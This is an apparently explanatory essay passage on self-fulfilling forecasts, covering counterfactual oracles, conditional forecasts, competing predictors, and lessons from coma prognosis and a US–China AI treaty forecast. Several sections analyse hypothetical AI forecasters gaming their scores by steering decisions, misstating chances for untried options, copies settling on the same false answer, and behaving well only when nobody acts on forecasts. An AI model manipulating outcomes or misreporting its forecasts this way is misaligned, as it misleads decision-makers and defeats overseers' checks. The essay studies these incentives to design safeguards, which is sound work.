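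### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

One way to remove the reward for influence is to grade a forecast only when it could not have had any. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke described such a design, called a counterfactual oracle, in 2017. It works as follows:

1. The AI makes its forecast without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. A random draw, with a chance of perhaps 1 in 100, decides that the forecast stays hidden.
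3. If it stays hidden, the AI later receives a score based on what happened.
4. If people read it, the AI receives no score for it.

Because only unread forecasts are scored, a forecaster can't improve its score by steering the outcome. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The silent period in the Pennsylvania cancer clinics was similar, since clinicians did not receive the model's predictions.

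The main weakness is that readers learn what would happen without the forecast rather than what will happen once they have read it. Suppose a negotiation would have a 30% chance of success if nobody published a forecast. The AI should then answer 30%. But once the negotiators read that number, the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 38%, so the forecast is wrong. The error would be larger for an event that people could easily prevent. An AI asked about an epidemic might correctly forecast that many people would die if nobody were warned. That is useful to know, but readers still need a forecast of what will happen after the warning.

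The design also wastes information. If only 1 forecast in 100 receives a score, training takes about a hundred times as many questions, but hiding more forecasts means withholding advice more often. A government would be reluctant to ask about a possible war and then let a random draw hide the answer. A hidden forecast may also be graded on events that other copies of the same AI influenced, if those copies answer similar questions and people read their answers. And because the forecasts that people read receive no score, the design offers no protection if the AI can tell in advance which ones they will be.

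### Forecasts for each option

De Neufville points out that decision-makers find the probability of one outcome hard to use on its own. Conditional forecasts are more useful to them and can also stop a forecast from influencing its own accuracy.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses a simplified Covid example to show how a conditional forecast can be correct even when it influences decisions. If policymakers expect many infections, they impose social distancing and there are few, but if they expect few, they do nothing and there are many. No single forecast can be right. The forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the policymakers do, because it affects infections only through their choice and covers both choices.

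This requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the decision. Suppose a minister receives a forecast for each negotiating strategy and the pessimistic one leaks. The other side may then stop making concessions whichever strategy the minister picks. The decision and the outcome must also have no hidden common cause. If the minister opens talks only after secret reports that the other side is ready, talks will have a better record than if the minister chose them for other reasons. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when we know only which things can affect which others, these conditions are both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

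Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, ordinary scoring may not reward it. Suppose talks have a 50% chance of ending a dispute, sanctions have a 10% chance, and the minister picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances accurately, the minister chooses talks, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives talks a 5% chance, the minister chooses sanctions, and the accurate 10% forecast for sanctions has an expected squared error of only 0.09. The false forecast is never scored because talks are never tried. The forecaster gets a better score, but the chance of ending the dispute falls from 50% to 10%.

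This resembles a doctor's false claim that a patient could not recover with treatment, which becomes impossible to check once treatment stops. Boeken and colleagues distinguish forecasts that are correct for the options people might take from forecasts that are also correct for the options they certainly won't. Outcomes can test forecasts only for the options people might take. Alexander suggests asking an AI for the effect of each choice, since, unlike a trader, it isn't trying to make money. He acknowledges that nobody could grade the answer afterwards, so this method relies on the AI being honest but doesn't reward honesty.

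There are several possible repairs:

- The decision-maker can sometimes choose at random and give extra weight to the scores for options that are rarely chosen. Every forecast then has some chance of a test, but the minister must occasionally pick the option that looks worse.
- The forecaster's reward can depend partly on how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with accuracy as an additional term. In the example, recommending sanctions by lying about talks would then lower the expected reward. But somebody has to express the decision-maker's aims as numbers, and a forecaster with a stake in the result has a reason to serve those numbers even if they are wrong.
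- The score can estimate the gap between the forecast and the true probability, leaving out the event's unpredictability.

The last repair responds most directly to the negotiation example, where the false forecast scored better only because it made the event more predictable. One way to estimate the gap is to multiply the errors from two independent cases with the same forecast. On average, the product equals the square of the gap. In the earlier table, that is 0.04 for a forecast of 0% and zero for a forecast of 50%, so the honest forecast scores better. A bank with thousands of similar loans could use this method, but a government with one negotiation could not because it has no second case.

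### Competing predictors

Rubi Hudson, who worked with Oesterheld on the 2023 paper, proposed in 2025 that predictors compete. Two predictors give conditional forecasts, the decision-maker chooses, and each predictor's reward is its own score minus the other's. If a choice makes the outcome easier to predict, both scores improve by the same amount, so neither predictor gains by steering the decision-maker towards it.

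Suppose both predictors give talks only a 5% chance of success, and the minister follows the highest forecast for any option. Either predictor could do better by giving the true probability, 50%, because the minister would then choose talks. Its expected squared error would be 0.25 and its rival's about 0.45, so it would win by about 0.20. A predictor that exaggerated the chance for sanctions would lose, because the minister would choose sanctions and the forecast would be tested. Competition can also remove the incentive to make falsely extreme unconditional forecasts. If the negotiators in the earlier example respond to the average of two forecasts, a predictor that announces 0% when its rival announces 50% can expect to lose by 0.10.

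The argument holds only if at least one predictor knows the truth and gains by revealing it. If both predictors sincerely believe that talks have a 5% chance, the minister chooses sanctions, both rewards are zero, and nobody discovers the mistake. The high error correlation that Spiro found makes this a practical concern, even if his figure is inflated. Two copies of the same model might also settle on the same false answer without communicating, since neither loses to the other as long as both give it. Using models from different companies would help only to the extent that the models know different things.

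### Reporting a set of probabilities

In June 2026 Heitzig proposed that predictors report sets instead of single numbers. In the bank-run example, an AI that must give one number has to pick 10%, 60% or 90%, and its choice may decide whether the bank survives. If it reports all three, it no longer makes that choice alone. A central bank could see from the set that the danger depends mostly on what depositors expect, and guarantee their deposits before anyone panics.

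A set of possible forecasts is harder to score than a single number. "Somewhere between 0% and 100%" is never wrong, so the score must penalise wide sets, and a predictor might then leave out a real possibility to make its set narrower. The outcome also tests only the possibility that people acted on. If the bank survives, its survival is no evidence about whether a 90% forecast would have caused a run. A set can also still influence people. If a newspaper prints that the chance of a run is 10%, 60% or 90% depending on what everyone believes, some depositors will withdraw their money to be safe.

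## Which clinical lessons apply to AI forecasters

King and Mertens discuss the coma example alongside predictive policing and credit scoring, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* uses forecasts of death and hospital readmission as running examples for machine learning in general. Both works are mainly about systems that score many similar people, not about an AI that gives a minister or a donor the probability of a one-off event. Applying the clinical findings to that kind of advice is an inference, and how well they apply depends on how closely the decision resembles withdrawing life support.

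### What a good track record leaves out

Tests for coma patients had near-perfect accuracy records while doctors' use of them was very likely causing some deaths. The explanation is not specific to medicine, and van Amsterdam and colleagues' argument applies equally when the thing given or withheld is money instead of treatment.

Suppose an AI tells an investor that each of 200 start-ups has a 5% chance of lasting five years. In fact, 30 would last with the investor's money and 10 without it. The investor turns them all down, 10 last, and the forecast looks perfectly calibrated, although the money would have saved another 20. Turning them down may still have been good business, but the investor can't tell from the record whether it was, or that more start-ups would have lasted with the money.

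Start-ups, grant applications and small loans resemble intensive care quite closely, because one decision-maker handles many similar cases and controls something they need.

AI forecasters' records come mostly from tournaments, so self-fulfilment has not yet distorted them. Once clients act on the forecasts, the records will include projects whose funding depended on what the systems predicted. Those records will have the same problem as hospitals' records, because a forecast of failure can lead clients to withdraw funding and so cause the failure it predicted.

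### Acting against some of the forecasts

Errors in medical prognosis became visible where doctors kept treating patients with poor prognoses, as in South Korea and Italy. To find similar errors, an organisation that relies on AI forecasts would need to let some projects go ahead despite poor forecasts. Grant-makers could do this more easily than hospitals, because continued treatment can keep patients alive against their wishes, and funding a few unpromising applicants by lottery carries no such risk.

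Suppose the AI gives each of 200 applicants a 5% chance of success if funded, and the donor funds 20 of them at random. If the forecasts are right, about one of the 20 will succeed, and the chance of four or more successes is less than 2%. If the true chance is 20%, about four will succeed. The 20 grants therefore give the donor evidence about the forecasts that no number of rejected applications could provide.

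Heads of government can seldom test a forecaster by randomizing their decisions. They are unlikely, for example, to impose sanctions by lottery. They can still compare a government that acted on a forecast with one that ignored it, much as researchers compared hospitals with different policies. This comparison has the same weakness as the hospital one, because a government that persists despite a pessimistic forecast may have had better prospects to begin with.

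### Waiting, second opinions and rules

Retesting in the second week corrected most of the false alarms among the German coma patients. A foundation could similarly require a second forecast six months later before it permanently closes a programme. The second forecast helps only if the situation could have changed in between, so asking the same AI again that afternoon would add little, just as repeating a reflex test adds little while the patient is still sedated.

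Waiting in a hospital usually keeps options open because treatment continues in the meantime, but in policy, delay can be irreversible. If a government waits for a second forecast before it responds to an epidemic, the disease spreads. A chance of agreement with another country may vanish when that country's leader changes. The clinical lesson about waiting therefore applies better to stopping something that is already running than to starting something new. Unlike a doctor deciding whether to remove a ventilator, a donor can also take a partial step while waiting, such as halving a budget for a year.

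The European rule that requires two bad signs after cardiac arrest protects patients partly because the tests measure different things. A sedative can suppress reflexes and distort an EEG, but it doesn't raise the blood protein NSE. Two AI forecasters that read the same news and run on similar language models are much less independent. Suppose each wrongly predicts failure for 10% of the projects that would succeed. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same project 1% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.77, the figure Spiro found for older models' errors, both will be wrong about 8% of the time. Spiro's figure is probably inflated, but even a correlation of 0.4 would put the rate between 4% and 5%.

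Spiro suggests that models from different companies make similar errors because they share training data and have similar fine-tuning and architectures. Human forecasters may not be a fully independent check either. On technology questions, the models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by an average of 25 percentage points. Metaculus forecasters had overestimated it by the same amount before ChatGPT's launch, though on only 16 questions. A second opinion would be more useful if it drew on different evidence, such as interviews with negotiators or the history of past arms treaties.

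These precautions don't work if people skip them. Even after the new guideline, about half of withdrawals in the Portuguese intensive care unit still came within 72 hours. A ministry that requires a second forecast before cancelling a programme can likewise expect some officials to skip it when they face a budget deadline. Unlike a printed guideline, software could withhold a forecast until the user has entered the options under consideration and a date for review, but an official in a hurry can ask another AI. Incentives can also work against a precaution, as naviHealth's targets for its case managers allegedly did.

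### A treaty with a 1% chance

FutureSearch forecast 1% and Preseen 2.2% on Scott Alexander's question about a US–China treaty to slow down AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement of roughly this kind. Under it, a coalition led by the two countries would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research, and verification would be central because the parties don't trust each other.

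Suppose the campaign's funders read these forecasts and withdraw, and no treaty follows. Anyone who scores the forecasts will count them as very accurate, and they might have been. But the treaty might instead have had a 10% chance with a well-funded campaign and almost none without it. If the AI thought the funders had only a one in ten chance of staying, its overall forecast would be roughly 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0% = 1%. That would be an honest answer to the question Alexander asked, but it would mislead a funder deciding whether to stay.

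Even if the funders stayed, the outcome could hardly show whether the chance of a treaty was 2% or 10%, because the campaign would probably fail in either case (98% or 90% of the time). Rejecting a 10% chance at the usual 5% significance level would take 29 similar campaigns, all funded to the end and all unsuccessful, and there will never be that many campaigns for a US–China AI treaty.

A useful record would therefore have to begin before the funders decide. It should define the treaty and set a deadline, which Alexander's account of the question does not mention. Wording makes a large difference. On Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, human forecasters at one point gave a 16% chance that by 2030 the two countries would be party to any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, a much broader category. The record should also contain two forecasts, one assuming continued funding and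 one assuming withdrawal, and say who saw them and what those people had planned to do before seeing them. After that, the most informative evidence would be about why the treaty failed.

| What to record | Suggests the forecast was sound | Suggests it fulfilled itself |
|---|---|---|
| Why funders left | They were leaving anyway | They had planned to stay until they saw the forecast |
| What stopped the treaty | Both governments refused limits on AI training, however good the verification | The governments wanted verification, but nobody had finished developing it |
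| Work that other funders continued | It had no effect on officials | Officials used it in the talks |
| Other projects that kept their funding despite low forecasts | They succeeded about as rarely as predicted | They succeeded much more often |

No single row is decisive. Funders who stay may have chosen the most promising work, and officials may praise research that changes nothing. But if talks collapsed because negotiators lacked a tool that a cancelled grant would have funded, that would be much better evidence of self-fulfilment than the absence of a treaty.

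Several diplomatic steps from late 2026 can be tracked. After a summit in Washington in September, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The dialogue was meant for sharing testing methods, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

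None of these steps limits AI training, and there are good reasons for a low forecast that have nothing to do with funders. In the same week, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged the US and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and the US had just tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China. An AI could be tested on whether it can predict if such diplomatic steps will happen by a given date. Forecasting presidential meetings well would show that it understands the diplomacy, but not that it knows what a campaign can achieve, because donors hardly influence those meetings.

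Even if the 1% forecast were correct, it would not by itself be a reason for the funders to leave. If a campaign costs $200 million and raises the chance of a treaty from 1% to 2%, it is worthwhile to anyone who values the treaty at more than $20 billion. If it raises the chance from 1% to only 1.01%, the treaty would have to be worth more than $2 trillion. The funders need to know how much their money would change the chance of a treaty, and neither forecast includes that information.

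The MacArthur Foundation has already faced a similar choice without AI. According to its *Nuclear Challenges* page, a review of its grants found no "line-of-sight" to its goals, which included a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable nuclear material by 2030. The foundation ended its nuclear grant-making in 2023. The Arms Control Association, which expected to take part in a final three-year, $30 million round of grants, criticised the decision in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. It reported that the foundation had given $104 million to 87 organisations since 2014.

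If there is no agreement by 2030, the foundation's judgement will look right. The same review found that grantees had helped keep important diplomatic channels open, but we don't know whether the funding could ever have produced an agreement. The foundation deserves credit for withdrawing gradually, which gave grantees time to find other donors and made it less likely that its pessimism would end their work.

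### How policy differs from intensive care

Switching off a ventilator affects survival directly, whereas a treaty depends on two governments, their militaries, their AI companies and unplanned events. A donor usually has little influence on the result, which limits how self-fulfilling a forecast that discourages funding can be. If funding raises the chance of a treaty from 1% to 1.2%, withdrawing it changes the outcome in only 1 case in 500, compared with 20 patients in 100 when life support is withdrawn in the invented coma example. The treaty case could still matter more because it would affect so many people, but its records would contain little information mainly because such cases are rare and complicated, rather than because the forecast had distorted them.

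Many policy forecasts also make the outcomes they predict less likely. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives examples such as floods, pandemics and climate change, where a frightening forecast leads people to build dikes, stay at home or cut emissions. The essay suggests that forecasters disagree about the risks of advanced AI partly because they assume different responses from companies and governments without saying so, and it recommends conditional forecasts. A government that judged its forecasters by accuracy alone might dismiss the most useful ones, just as a hospital might switch off a readmission model that was helping to prevent readmissions.

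Whether a forecast tends to fulfil or negate itself depends largely on its subject. A forecast that gives an effort little chance of success, such as founding a start-up, negotiating a treaty or treating a coma patient, tends to fulfil itself by discouraging the effort. A warning about a harm that people can prevent together tends to negate itself by prompting people to act. Bank runs are an exception, because each depositor who tries to escape the run makes it worse. The clinical record is most relevant to forecasts that discourage effort and is little help with warnings about harms such as pandemics.

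Medical scores have another limitation as a model for AI. The ICH Score adds up the same points whether or not a doctor will act on the total, so researchers can learn about its errors in a hospital that ignores it. An AI rewarded in training for accuracy on live questions might choose forecasts partly for their effects. If it could tell when people would act, its good behaviour in a trial where nobody acted would be weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. No evidence so far shows AI forecasters choosing forecasts for their effects, and clinical scores can't be used to estimate how likely this is. People can choose forecasts this way. The essay on catastrophic risks argues that climate scientists sound gloomier in the popular media than in their papers because they fear that a reassuring forecast would weaken the response.

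The number of people who rely on one forecaster also matters. Korean doctors exposed weaknesses in European guidelines because they made different decisions about similar patients. If every foundation consulted the same AI and dropped the same projects, no such comparison would exist, and a single error would affect them all. The American coma guideline of 2006 is a partial precedent because it gave doctors across the country the same error rates. But an AI company could learn far faster than a medical society. It could log every forecast, ask clients what they decided, and show the forecast to only a random half of those who agreed to take part.

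Responsibility is also harder to assign for an AI forecast than for a doctor's, because the same doctor often makes the forecast and helps to act on it. King and Mertens point out that when different people make and use a prediction, each can disclaim the result. An AI company can say that it only estimated a probability, and a donor who withdrew because of the estimate can say that the project was going to fail anyway. If the donor believes this, they may never notice that withdrawing helped cause the failure.

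### How serious a warning is the medical record?

Doctors were far better placed to catch their errors than most governments are. They saw thousands of similar patients, published their results and had good reason to care whether the tests were right. Yet for decades they reported error rates of zero while the withdrawal of life support hid mistakes. Governments that rely on AI forecasts will usually have fewer cases, less openness and slower feedback, so they are unlikely to do better without a deliberate effort.

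Some evidence also suggests that governments can make pessimistic forecasts come true. Fatás argues in *Europe's fiscal policy doom loop* that this happened between 2010 and 2014 with estimates of potential output, the amount an economy could produce with its workers and factories in normal use. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy could produce 100 but is producing 96 in a recession, and the government has a deficit of 3. If each unit of lost output adds half a unit to the deficit, the recession accounts for 2, which will disappear when it ends. The remaining 1 is within the government's limit, so no cuts are needed. But if economists wrongly estimate potential output at 97, the recession seems to account for only 0.5, and the government cuts spending by 1.5 to stay within the same limit. The cuts deepen the recession, firms cancel investments, and some workers lose their skills for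 good. Potential output then falls to 97, which makes the economists' estimate appear to have been correct.

Kuang and Mitra (2025), in *Potential Output Pessimism and Austerity in the European Union*, built a model in which pessimism and austerity reinforce each other in this way and prolong a recession. Their model shows that the loop could explain part of Europe's slump, but it can't establish how much. The financial crisis may have done lasting damage, in which case the pessimism was partly justified. As with hospitals, comparing countries is difficult, because the countries that cut spending most were often in the worst condition. Even so, the European case is closer to AI policy advice than any coma study is, and it involved ordinary economic estimates that nobody designed to influence their own accuracy.

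A sceptic can answer that the medical record is less alarming than it sounds. Most patients whose life support was withdrawn would probably have died or survived with severe disability, and the better tests produced almost no visible errors when doctors in Korea and Italy kept treating. Radboudumc's *Bias in research on neuroprognostication* notes that clinicians regard self-fulfilling prognoses as unavoidable, because some patients would never have accepted continued treatment. By the same reasoning, most of the projects that AI forecasters rate poorly may deserve the rating, and every donor has to reject some projects.

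This is a good reason not to treat each withdrawal as a mistake, but it gives little reason to trust the forecasts, since doctors learned which tests were reliable only because some of them kept treating patients. The ethical defence also does not apply well to donors, because a donor who stops funding a campaign cannot appeal to a patient's right to refuse treatment. The donor has to argue that the money will do more good elsewhere, which requires a fair estimate of what it would have done in the campaign.

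The sceptic also argues that leaders often ignore forecasts, and that a forecast nobody follows can't fulfil itself. SUPPORT's survival estimates hardly changed care, and Alexander kept hoping for a treaty after he saw the 1%. This is probably the best reason to expect little self-fulfilment from AI advice to politicians in the near future. It applies much less to organisations that build forecasts into routine decisions, as UnitedHealth allegedly did, because their employees may need permission to disagree. Leaders who ignore only the forecasts they dislike may also follow a low forecast for a project they already wanted to cancel. The projects that survive low forecasts will then mostly be those with powerful supporters, so their results will be a poor guide to how the cancelled projects would have fared.
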